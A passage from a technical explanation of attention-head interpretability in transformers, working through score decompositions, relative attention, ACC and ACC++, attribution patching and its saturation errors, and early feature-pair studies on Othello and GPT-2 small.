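$$\log\frac{A_j}{A_k} = \sum_p\sum_q a_p^{(i)}\,\bigl(a_q^{(j)} - a_q^{(k)}\bigr)\,M_{pq}.$$

In the example, position 1 scores 2 more than position 2, so its weight is $e^2$, or 7.4, times as large. The pair *a*–*c* accounts for the whole difference, because *b*–*d*, which supplies a third of the score at position 1, adds the same amount at position 2. Position 3 has neither key feature, so position 1 scores 3 more than it does, with 2 coming from *a*–*c* and 1 from *b*–*d*. The explanation for the weight on position 1 therefore depends on which position it is compared with. When *c* appears at position 2, the weight on position 1 falls sharply,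 but its ratio to the weight on position 3 stays at 20, because neither score has changed.

A single weight depends on all these comparisons together:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq j} e^{-(s_j - s_k)}}.$$

Each difference in the sum is bilinear in the features, but the attention weight is not, because softmax exponentiates the differences, sums the results and divides. The decomposition therefore does not extend to the weights, which the head multiplies by the values to form its output.

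One can also compare a position with the average of all positions. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts the mean score for each destination and calls the result the energy field. Softmax gives the same pattern from these centred scores as from the original ones. The centred scores sum to zero, so one can rise only if others fall. Each also equals the logarithm of the position's weight minus the average logarithm over all positions. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, reading a passage of Dickens, the opening token's centred score averaged 6.1, which corresponds to a weight roughly 450 times the geometric mean of the weights. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from almost every destination.

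### Singular vectors and relative attention

Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University have built a series of methods that trace attention back to its causes without a feature dictionary. They take their directions from the head's own matrix. Its singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

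where the $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular query-side directions, the $v_k$ are mutually perpendicular key-side directions, and the numbers $\sigma_k$ give their strengths. Each query-side direction interacts with exactly one key-side direction, so the table of coefficients has no cross terms. A head of GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs, compared with the millions of pairs that a dictionary produces. The drawback is that nothing guarantees that a singular direction corresponds to a readable feature.

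Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small on a standard task, indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John went to a shop, the text ends with "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". On 256 such prompts, they looked at cases where a head placed more than half its attention on one token other than the first. They treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise. This usually left 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three.

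This early version explains one score at a time. A term that adds 5 to the score at every position would count as an important cause of attention, although softmax cancels it. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, dealt with this in a successor method known as ACC. They ask for the smallest set of upstream components, and the smallest subspace those components write to, without which the head would not have attended to a given token. To make the search tractable, they replace softmax with a linear measure, which their conference poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* defines as the score minus the average of the other scores:

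$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of positions the destination can attend to. They call it relative attention. It equals Lee's centred score multiplied by $n/(n-1)$.

Position 1 of the example has a relative attention of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. When *c* appears at position 2, this falls to 1.5, so the measure reflects competition. Because relative attention is a weighted sum of scores, ACC can divide it exactly among the singular directions, and then among the earlier components that wrote to them.

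If a position receives more than an equal share ($1/n$) of the attention, its relative attention is positive, because the exponential of its score must exceed the average exponential, which is never smaller than the exponential of the average score. But a position with positive relative attention can still receive less than an equal share. If *c* had strength 2 at position 2, the scores would be 3, 5 and 0. Position 1 would then have a relative attention of 0.5 but a weight of only 0.12, below the equal share of 0.33.

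With this method, Franco and Crovella found small subspaces for individual attention decisions and assembled a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. Intervening on the signals in these subspaces changed the model's task performance but left the residual streams very similar to the originals. They also found a surprising degree of coordination across heads, as well as "control signals" that produce attention sinks.

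To see what the linear measure leaves out, we can rewrite the softmax derivative in a similar form. If the scores change by small amounts $\Delta s_k$, then

$$\Delta A_j \approx A_j(1-A_j)\Bigl(\Delta s_j - \sum_{k\neq j}\frac{A_k}{1-A_j}\,\Delta s_k\Bigr).$$

Both measures compare a change at position $j$ with an average of the changes at the other positions. Softmax weights those positions by how much attention each already receives, whereas relative attention weights them equally. For position 1 in the example, softmax gives positions 2 and 3 weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and relative attention gives them 0.5 each. The two averages can differ greatly in a long text, where a few positions may receive nearly all the attention that doesn't go to $j$.

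Relative attention therefore includes the irrelevant variation that softmax suppresses. Lowering the score at position 3 from 0 to −10 triples the relative attention of position 1, from 2.5 to 7.5, but raises its weight only from 0.84 to 0.88. Relative attention also lacks the factor $A_j(1-A_j)$, so it never saturates. Raising a position's score from 10 to 12 adds 2 to its relative attention, just as raising the score from 1 to 3 does.

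### ACC++ and the true attention weight

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) abandon relative attention for these reasons in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They report that this linear substitute had added spurious components to the circuits. Their revised method, ACC++, works on the softmax weight itself. It splits the destination's stream into pieces, each written by one earlier component along one singular direction, and records how much each piece adds to the score at every position.

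ACC++ then credits the pieces using integrated gradients, a general technique for nonlinear functions. It scales all the scores from zero, where attention is uniform, to their actual values, and adds up each piece's effect on the chosen weight along the way. The credits sum to the difference between the final weight and the uniform weight.

We can apply the same calculation to the example, with the query features *a* and *b* as the pieces. Feature *a* adds 2 at position 1 and nothing elsewhere, and feature *b* adds 1 at each of positions 1 and 2.

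| What is explained at position 1 | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* | Share of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (3) | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Relative attention (2.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Weight above an equal share (0.51) | 0.43 | 0.08 | 16% |

The credit to *b* shrinks because *b* also raises the strongest competitor's score. The last row uses uniform attention as the starting point, and a different starting point would give different credits.

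ACC++ removes pieces in order of credit, starting with the highest. After each removal, it recomputes the full pattern, and it stops when the chosen weight falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share. In the example, removing *a* leaves scores of 1, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.42, which is below even the lowest of these thresholds. The explanation then consists of *a* alone, although *b* supplied a third of the score. The procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible set, because it does not update the credits as the pattern changes.

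On the key side, ACC++ removes a piece from all positions at once, because the competing keys may carry it too. Removing *d* from position 1 alone would lower that position's weight from 0.84 to 0.67. Removing *d* from positions 1 and 2 lowers it only to 0.79, because position 2's score falls by the same amount.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. For indirect object identification, the average number of edges fell from 639 with ACC to 154 with ACC++ in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Agreement with circuits from earlier research stayed about the same. These figures do not isolate the benefit of using the true softmax, because ACC++ also defines its pieces more narrowly and stops once the weight is below the threshold, whereas ACC collects enough contributions to account for all the relative attention.

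Most of the signals in the new circuits use a single singular direction. To test whether the signals are interpretable, Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal and another judge whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M, and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The test distinguishes meaningful descriptions from chance, but it is a weak measure of how complete they are.

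The circuits also show that a head can attend to the right token for different reasons on different texts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the correct name first appears before or after the other name. If the correct name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a parallel pair, and a head in the tenth layer uses this mark to find the name. If it comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

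ACC++ thus explains individual attention weights without a linear substitute for softmax, but the edges in its circuits are specific to one prompt and have no weight that stays the same across inputs. ACC++ also does not trace signals back through MLPs. When an MLP writes a signal that directs a head's attention, ACC++ identifies the MLP but not the earlier components that caused it to write that signal.

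## Why feature edges through attention change with the input

An attention head multiplies each position's value by its attention weight, so a feature can influence a later feature by changing the value, the attention weight, or both. A graph edge can represent the influence through the value. The influence through the attention weight depends on what the other positions contain, so an edge that includes it changes in strength, and sometimes in sign, from one input to another.

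### Value, key and query terms

Take one head, a destination $i$ and a later feature $r$ at that destination. If the head gave position $j$ all of its attention, it would add

$$y_j = e_r \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the pre-activation of $r$. With its actual pattern it adds the weighted average $z = \sum_j A_j y_j$.

Now raise the activation of a feature $f$ at position $k$ by a small amount, treating the normalisation factors as constants and leaving out biases and errors. The product rule gives one term for the change in $y_k$ and further terms for the changes in the pattern. A change in one score moves every attention weight, but the combined effect on the output is simple. One more unit of score at position $m$ changes $z$ at the rate

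$$\sum_j y_j \frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_m} = A_m\,(y_m - z).$$

Drawing attention to a position therefore raises the output if that position writes more than the current average, and lowers it if the position writes less. The total effect of the feature is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_f^{(k)}} = \underbrace{A_k\,(e_r \cdot W_{OV}\, d_f)}_{\text{value}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_k\,(y_k - z)\sum_p a_p^{(i)} M_{pf}}_{\text{key}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{1}[k=i]\sum_m A_m\,(y_m - z)\sum_q a_q^{(m)} M_{fq}}_{\text{query}}.$$

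These terms are the feature-level counterparts of V-, K- and Q-composition. The query term exists only for features at the destination, because the query comes from that position alone.

In the running example, the weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 were 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the three positions write 2, −1 and 0 to the later feature, the output is 0.84 × 2 − 0.11, or about 1.57. Adding the key feature *c* to position 2 changes the weights to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the output falls to 0.49. If *c* writes nothing to the later feature, its value term is zero, and the whole fall of 1.09 comes from the key side.

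The output rises at a rate of 0.72 per unit of query feature *a* but only 0.07 per unit of query feature *b*, because *b* raises the scores of positions 1 and 2 equally and those positions push the output in opposite directions. Removing *a* lowers the output by 1.15, while removing *b* lowers it by 0.11.

### What an edge weight can carry

The value term is the edge formula from the background section, and an edge can represent it exactly given the prompt's attention pattern. Only the attention weight changes between prompts, so we can compare an edge across two prompts by dividing out the attention weight in each.

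The key term has no comparable constant because it depends on the query features at the destination, the amount that position 2 writes, and the average over all positions. If position 1 wrote −2 instead of 2, the output would start at −1.80, and adding *c* to position 2 would raise it to −1.46. Changing the value at position 1 therefore changes the effect of *c* from −1.09 to +0.34, even though *c*, position 2 and all the attention weights are the same as before.

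An edge that carries only the value term can also have the wrong sign. Let *c* write 1 to the later feature, so that adding it to position 2 raises what that position writes from −1 to 0. With a frozen attention pattern, the prediction is a rise of 0.11. In fact the output falls by 0.60, because *c* also draws attention away from position 1. For a change of this size, the exact accounting is

$$\Delta z = \sum_j A_j\,\Delta y_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\, y_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\,\Delta y_j,$$

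which here comes to 0.114 − 1.086 + 0.374 = −0.598. The last sum is the additional attention multiplied by the additional value. It belongs to the value path and the pattern jointly, and an edge list has to assign it to one of them by convention or leave it out.

How much the pattern terms matter in a real model depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two ways of transferring information from one run of a model to another. Replacing a whole activation vector had an effect that ran mostly outside the attention weights, with 0.90 of it remaining when the weights were frozen. Exchanging only the part of the vector along a learned direction had additional effects that ran largely through the attention weights at the position where the experiment read the model's output. A frozen pattern can therefore be a good approximation for one intervention and a poor one for another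 in the same model.

### Gradients taken at one point

The standard way to measure a component's effect is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a second prompt that differs in a relevant way. They then insert one component's activation from the second run into the first and record how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so testing many components soon takes too much compute. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

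Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate, the change in each activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once. The gradient through an attention head includes the value, key and query terms, so the method accounts for the attention pattern, but it evaluates these terms only at a single point. For the addition of *c*, a gradient taken at the start predicts a change of −0.59, about half the true −1.09. A gradient taken after the addition predicts −1.45.

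Saturation makes the error far worse. With scores of 10, 1 and 0 and the same values of 2, −1 and 0, a patch that replaces the key at position 2 and raises its score from 1 to 12 lowers the output by 2.64. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.004, because position 2 starts with a weight of only 0.00012. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 9 here.

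Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used integrated gradients to handle this problem for the nodes of their graphs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. To estimate a feature's effect, they moved its activation in ten equal steps between its values on the two prompts and averaged the gradients along the way. Plain gradients were usually accurate but underestimated the effects of features in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging gave much better estimates.

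Applied to *c*, the ten-step average gives −1.13, within 4 per cent of the true change:

| Estimate of the effect of adding *c* | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 0 |
| Gradient at the start | −0.59 |
| Gradient at the end | −1.45 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | −1.13 |
| Actual change | −1.09 |

Marks and colleagues, however, used plain gradients at the clean input for the edges. An edge's score is the product of the change in the earlier feature, the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and the gradient of the output with respect to the later feature. When the edge passes through attention, the second of these factors is the sum of the three terms above, evaluated on one input.

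This work's formulas block gradients only through the autoencoders' errors, so the attention pattern can vary. Friedman and colleagues list the work among the methods that treat attention as a constant, which is not quite accurate. But its edges do not separate copied information from redirected attention, so they do not explain the attention pattern.

One of their circuits handles subject-verb agreement in sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its features represent whether the subject is singular or plural. Others mark the boundary of the relative clause and help move that information to the end of the clause. A gradient edge from a boundary feature is a single number, which is compatible with either a head copying the feature or the feature changing where the head attends.

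For tasks built from templates, Marks and colleagues average each edge over many examples. This gives a more stable number, but the edge's effect still depends on the input. An edge with an effect of −1.09 on half the examples and +0.34 on the rest, as with *c* above, would average about −0.38, which describes neither group.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues handle saturation more directly with a method they call AtP\*, which recomputes the softmax instead of differentiating it. To estimate the effect of replacing a query or key, they compute the new attention pattern exactly, subtract the old one, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights. Only the part of the model after the softmax is still approximated linearly.

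For the single head in the example, the estimate is exact because the output is a weighted sum of 2, −1 and 0, so its gradient with respect to the attention weights is those three values. Multiplying each value by the change in its weight and adding the results gives −1.09 when *c* is added, and −2.64 in the saturated case, where the ordinary gradient gave −0.004.

A naive version would recompute a full pattern for every key and every query that attends to it. Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this work because changing one key leaves the other positions' attention weights in the same proportions. The new weight on the changed position follows from its log-odds,

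$$\log\frac{A_k'}{1-A_k'} = \log\frac{A_k}{1-A_k} + \Delta s_k,$$

and the remaining weights shrink by a common factor. In the example, the log-odds of position 2 rise from −2.05 to −0.05, so its weight becomes 0.49, and the other two weights each fall by 42 per cent. With this shortcut, the correction for all queries and keys together costs less than two forward passes.

They tested the correction on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using exact activation patching as the reference. One test on the largest model compared a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these had a large effect on some attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the errors. Recomputing the softmax made these errors much less common and accounted for most of the improvement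 in this test. A second correction, for effects that nearly cancel along different paths, accounted for the rest.

This benefit applies to the search for important components. Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well their method ranks components, but they present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. Ranking is enough for their purpose because they then use exact patching on the top candidates, but a weighted graph also requires accurate effect sizes.

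They also worked out how to extend the method to edges but did not test this version. An edge into a query or key affects scores at many positions, so the correction multiplies the main part of the computation by up to half the number of tokens, or about 50 for a 100-token prompt. The resulting edges would still describe only one pair of prompts. Recomputing the softmax removes an approximation error, but a feature's true effect on the attention pattern still depends on the other features.

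### What followed

Both methods date from March 2024, and later work has varied the choice of path and the rule for passing credit backward. A common successor for component graphs, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages gradients while the whole input moves from the second prompt to the clean one (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). Marks and colleagues moved one activation at a time, so their average measured the response to that activation alone. In EAP-IG, the attention patterns along the path also reflect every other difference between the prompts. *Beyond Patching* notes that suitable pairs of prompts are easy to construct from templates but much harder to find for natural text.

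*EAP-GP* (2025) also aims to reduce the effect of saturation. It starts from the observation that integrated gradients depend heavily on the chosen path and starting point. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching alongside EAP-IG. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs only one backward pass. ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, also uses integrated gradients and labels each edge as acting on the destination or the source.

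Another recent method, from *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), traces credit backward from the output through the keys, queries and values of each head separately. On GPT-2 small, it recovered the three known connections between groups of heads in the indirect object circuit, including whether each ran through keys, queries or values. It also ranked the correct name as the most important token on 97 per cent of prompts. When the method uses all three routes, it gives each a third of the credit by convention, although the relative sizes of the value, key and query terms vary with the input. The routes it identifies are therefore more informative than the amounts of credit it assigns to them.

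Many recent feature graphs omit the pattern terms. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built transcoder graphs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, in what they describe as the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far. Their direct effects are exact if the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held at their values on the prompt. This means they compute the value term exactly and set the other two to zero.

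### How the polynomial grows with depth

Softmax causes many of these difficulties, so it is worth asking what would remain without it. Some models do use attention without normalisation, called lightning attention. In this variant the scores themselves serve as the weights, and the contribution to the later feature is

$$z = \sum_j s_{ij}\, y_j = \sum_j \sum_{p,q,f} a_p^{(i)}\, a_q^{(j)}\, a_f^{(j)}\; M_{pq}\,(e_r \cdot W_{OV}\, d_f).$$

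Each term multiplies three activations, one each from the query, key and value, so the output is a cubic polynomial whose coefficients depend only on the parameters. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (2026) gives the same formula for the entries of the token vectors, where each coefficient is the product of an entry of the query-key matrix and an entry of the value matrix.

Without softmax, positions would not compete for attention. In the running example, the output would be 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Adding *c* to position 2 would lower it by 2, whatever position 1 contained. The effect of *c* would still depend on the query features at the destination and on what position 2 writes.

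Polynomials are closed under composition, so stacking such layers gives another polynomial, with coefficients that are the same on every input. But each layer multiplies three copies of the previous layer's output, so the degree triples. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) show in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that a network of $L$ such layers has degree $3^L$ in its input. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, this would be 531,441. Their networks have no residual connections, but adding them would introduce lower-degree terms and leave the highest degree unchanged.

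The number of terms grows even faster than the degree. Suppose a text has ten positions with 20 active features at each. One head then produces 20 × 20 × 20 × 10, or 80,000, terms for a single later feature. With two layers of one head each, every term contains nine activations, and the formula of Henry and colleagues sums over four positions instead of one. That makes $20^9 \times 10^4$, or about five quadrillion, terms before combining duplicates. With $L$ layers, the sum runs over $(3^L-1)/2$ positions, which is 13 for three layers.

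Henry and colleagues show that one matrix per layer and the product of all the value matrices determine the entire polynomial, but this compact description is hard to read as a list of interactions between input features. Treating each layer's features as new nodes limits the growth by keeping every step cubic. But each interaction then joins three earlier features to a later one, so the result is no longer a graph with ordinary edges between pairs.

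With the softmax restored, the network is no longer a polynomial, because its output becomes a ratio of sums of exponentials. Freezing the attention patterns avoids this problem but still leaves many paths. According to Kamath and colleagues, the number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through one of 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, so there are 13³ = 2,197 routes across three attention layers.

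### An induction circuit

Depth also allows one head's output to determine where another head attends. The standard example is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. After "Ada Lovelace met Ada", the model predicts "Lovelace". A circuit of two heads in successive layers can do this:

1. The first head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Lovelace", it copies information about "Ada" into the residual stream, so that "Lovelace" now has a feature for "the previous token was Ada".
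2. The second head attends from the final "Ada". Its query contains a feature for the current token, "Ada", and this has a large pair coefficient with the feature that the first head wrote. The second head therefore attends to "Lovelace".
3. Its OV circuit copies "Lovelace" to the final position, where it raises the probability of that word.

This is K-composition, since the first head's output enters the second head's key. Let $i$ be the final position, $j$ the position of "Lovelace" and $d$ the decoder vector for "Ada". The part of the second head's score that matters is

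$$a_{\text{Ada}}^{(i)} \; A^{(1)}_{j,\,j-1}\; a_{\text{Ada}}^{(j-1)} \; \bigl(d^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, d\bigr),$$

where the numbers in brackets indicate the layer. The last factor depends only on the parameters. The other three are the strength of "Ada" at the end, the first head's attention from "Lovelace" to the token before it, and the strength of "Ada" at its first appearance.

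For example, suppose the text has five positions, including a start marker at the beginning. Suppose also that both activations are 1, the first head's attention weight is 0.9 and the last factor is 5. The second head then gives "Lovelace" a score of 4.5. For simplicity, let the other four positions have scores of 0, so "Lovelace" receives a weight of 0.96. If "Lovelace" has a value of 1 and the other positions have values of 0, the output is also 0.96.

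Replacing the first "Ada" with "Bea" removes the match, so all five positions receive a weight of 0.2 and the output falls by 0.76. With the second head's pattern frozen, the predicted change is zero. A gradient taken on the original text predicts a fall of only 0.18, because the head's attention was already close to saturation.

A graph with frozen patterns would contain a strong edge from "Lovelace" to the output. It could also contain the edge from the first "Ada" to the feature "the previous token was Ada", because the first head carries that information through its values. But no edge would connect this feature to the output through the second head, because the feature only affects where that head attends. Pruning nodes that have no influence on the output would then remove the feature, and the graph would not show why the model chose "Lovelace". Kamath and colleagues later found the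 same two-step mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Even this small circuit multiplies more activations together than a single head can. Without softmax, its main term would be a product of five activations: one from the final query, three from the first head's output, and one from the value at "Lovelace". If the second head's query and value also came from first-layer heads, the term would reach the full degree of nine.

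## Early attempts to split scores into feature pairs

Between February and June 2024, two groups of researchers used the pairwise expansion to explain individual attention scores in small transformers. Their features came from dictionaries built to reconstruct activations, without regard to queries or keys. For several heads, they produced a readable explanation of why the head attended where it did. But they chose the heads and most of the texts by hand, and no experiment showed that a particular pair of features causes the attention.

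### Move colour in Othello

He et al. published the first of these studies. Their Othello model has 1.2 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of only 128 dimensions. It receives a game as a list of the squares played and predicts which squares are legal for the next move. The list doesn't include who made each move, but players normally alternate, so a move's colour can usually be inferred from its position in the list.

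Colour matters because the model represents each disc as belonging either to the player who has just moved or to the opponent. A black disc counts as "own" after a black move and as "opponent's" after a white one. A head that copies board information from earlier moves must therefore treat the two players' moves differently. In the game that He and colleagues traced, one head copied information from the same player's earlier moves and another from the opponent's.

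They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the token embedding and on the output of each attention layer and MLP, all of which are added to the residual stream. They chose not to train dictionaries on the stream itself because dictionaries at different depths contain different features, which makes it hard to see what the layers between them added.

One head in the second layer attends mainly to the opponent's moves. To explain it, He and colleagues took a single large score, from token 14 (a black move) to token 13 (a white move), and listed the feature pairs that contributed most. The query side consisted of the position vector and a feature from the first attention layer, both indicating black. The key side consisted of the position vector and two first-layer features, which indicate white. They concluded that position vectors and low-level colour features together produce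 the head's pattern.

One score is not enough to support that conclusion. To attend from a black move to white moves, the head has to score white moves higher than black ones. He and colleagues expanded only the score of a white move, and they acknowledge that their method does not explain the relative strength of scores.

They also did not intervene on the pairs. The score is exactly bilinear once the normalisation scale is fixed, so they reasoned that deleting a feature and recomputing the score should give the value already in the expansion. They therefore compared their attributions with deletion experiments only for MLPs. This reasoning holds for the score, but it leaves open whether the head would attend elsewhere without the feature, or whether the model would predict different moves.

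About 75 per cent of the features in each dictionary were practically never active, probably because the sparsity penalty was too weak. The rest were active often, and He and colleagues count about 1,000 active features in each residual stream. With that many at both positions, one score would contain about a million feature pairs, of which they discuss a handful. They describe attention to the opponent as relatively universal behaviour for this head, but say their circuit analysis is based on particular inputs and do not claim a universal understanding of the model.

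### Brackets and repeated words in GPT-2 small

In May 2024, Ge and colleagues, from the same group at Fudan University, moved to a real language model. They first held the attention patterns fixed and traced how features affect a result through the values. They then split the attention scores of the heads that were important in this process into feature pairs. This made the choice of scores less arbitrary than in the Othello study, but limited the analysis to heads that had already carried something important on the chosen text.

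The simplest case is a feature in the second attention layer that is active inside square brackets. On a short string of numbers with nested brackets, an opening-bracket feature from the first MLP supplied 103 to 314 per cent of this feature's activation, depending on the token. Shares above 100 per cent are possible because other features, chiefly one for closing brackets, reduce its activation. On average, one head carried 84 per cent of the contribution.

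This head's attention to brackets comes mainly from a bias, so its explanation hardly involves query features. The explanation is still incomplete, because attention to an opening bracket weakens as the sentence goes on, whereas a constant bias and an unchanged bracket feature would add the same amount to the score from every later token. Position, normalisation or competition from other tokens could explain the decline, but we can't determine which from the bias term.

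The second case is induction, on a curated sentence in which "video in WebM" appears twice. At the second "Web", a feature in the sixth attention layer raises the probability of "M". Most of its activation comes from features of the first "M", one of which supplies 35 per cent. Ge and colleagues then examined why the head attends to that "M". The largest feature pairs generally combined "Web" features on the query side with features for "the previous token was Web" on the key side.

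They then traced the key side one step further back. A third-layer head writes the "previous token was Web" features, and it attends to the preceding token largely because of features that collect position information. Together, the two expansions recovered both steps of the induction circuit described earlier, this time using features from a trained dictionary.

It remains unclear how complete the account is. Based on the average numbers of active features that Ge and colleagues report for each dictionary, about 560 features are active in the stream entering the sixth layer, so a single score expands into more than 300,000 pairs. Their explanation identifies two query features and two key features as the main ones, which form four pairs, and relies on the theme these features share.

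### Dictionaries for attention outputs

A different experiment on the same head suggests that the "Web" pairs are not enough. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, which is mainly about what attention layers write. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of all heads in a layer, just before the output matrix. At that point each head has its own block of entries, so a feature's direction splits into one slice per head, and the length of each slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature.

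GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer, called 5.1 and 5.5 because numbering starts at zero. Ge and colleagues had examined 5.1. The features Kissane and colleagues found for this head suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens. They tested this on natural text by replacing the token before the repeated one. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

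In the WebM sentence, the equivalent change would replace the "in" before the second "Web". The query would still contain "Web" and the key would still contain "the previous token was Web", but if head 5.1 behaved as it did on average, it would stop attending to "M". Some further pair, perhaps one that matches the word before "Web", must normally be necessary. Someone expanding the score on a text where both words repeat would have no reason to look for this pair, because the score is high and the most obvious pair is near the top of the list.

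Kissane and colleagues also found that heads rarely have only one role. They examined the ten features most strongly linked to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. One head in the eleventh layer both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses, and removing it hurt both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer. They note that ten features per head is a small sample. But if most heads have several roles, a feature pair found on one text may explain only one of them.

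Their tool for tracing information through a text, recursive direct feature attribution, works backward from an attention feature:

1. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed and splits the feature's activation into contributions from each source position.
2. It splits the contribution of one source position among the residual-stream features there.
3. It splits each of those features among the earlier layers that wrote it.
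4. It splits the output of an earlier attention layer into attention features and starts again from one of them.

Kissane and colleagues had no transcoders, so they could not continue a trace through an MLP. They traced one example, "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", from a feature in the eleventh layer. The word "is" contributed most to this feature (0.52), followed by "friend" (0.31) and "Dave" (0.11). One route from "is" led to a feature in the third layer that is active just after the name "Dave". Information about Dave therefore reaches the end of the sentence partly through "is".

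The trace does not explain why the last token attended to "is", because the method takes the attention pattern as given. Kissane and colleagues list query-key circuits among the parts of the transformer that they leave unexplained. The explanation of the value side is also incomplete, because the largest single contribution at "is" came from the dictionary's error term.

### Two orders of names

The most detailed early evidence on feature pairs comes from indirect object identification, a task both groups studied. One prompt opens with "John and Mary" going to a store and breaks off after "John gave the bag to", so the answer, "Mary", is the second of the two opening names. Swapping those names puts the answer first. Researchers had previously described a single circuit for both orders, ending in name mover heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output.

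Ge and colleagues examined one prompt of each kind. The same heads took part in both, but the features were completely different. When "Mary" comes second, its token has a feature for the second of two things joined by "and". The repeated "John" activates an induction feature indicating that "and" followed this name before. The final token receives this information and acquires a feature for retrieving whatever came after "and". The name mover head then matches that feature with the one on "Mary". When "Mary" comes first, its token instead has a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic, and the final token retrieves that. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous and warn that such input-specific analyses might not carry over to other settings.

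Kissane and colleagues reached a similar view with more prompts. In an appendix, they isolated a single path to the score of name mover head 9.9. An attention feature $p$ from the sixth layer, active at the repeated name, travels through head 8.6 to the final token and enters the query there. On the key side is a residual-stream feature $q$ at the second name in the sentence. Apart from normalisation and the attention weight of head 8.6, the pair adds

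$$a_p\, a_q\, \bigl(W_{OV}^{(8.6)}\, d_p\bigr)^{\top} W_{QK}^{(9.9)}\, d_q.$$

Here $d_p$ is the direction the attention feature writes to the stream. Restricting the query to one path and one dictionary leaves far fewer pairs than a full expansion does.

Four query-side features and two key-side features dominated. The query-side features indicate whether a repeated name had earlier appeared before or after "and". The key-side features are active on names that follow "and". If the repeated name had appeared before "and", the feature pairs raised the score of the name after "and", which is the right answer. If the repeated name was the one after "and", the pairs lowered its score.

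These eight pairs explained 62 per cent of the variance in the path's scores over 100 prompts, while all terms involving a dictionary error explained about 15 per cent. This was the only early study to measure how much a few pairs account for across many inputs. The 62 per cent figure covers one path into one head, on sentences built from templates. The pairs also have opposite effects for the two orders of names, so some of the variance they explain may be the difference between the two templates.

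Kissane and colleagues did run causal tests, but on the query-side features. Hundreds of features in the sixth attention layer were active at the repeated name on at least one prompt. When they deleted these features one at a time, only three deletions lowered the model's preference for the right name by more than 0.2 on average. All three features are among the four in the dominant pairs. They found the same three when they removed features only from the values of heads such as 8.6.

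Kissane and colleagues also ran a test without the dictionaries. They replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with those from an altered prompt. When the altered prompt had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93 per cent of the model's preference remained, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", 43 per cent remained. Other replacements for "and" ranged from 29 per cent for "including" to 68 per cent for "plus".

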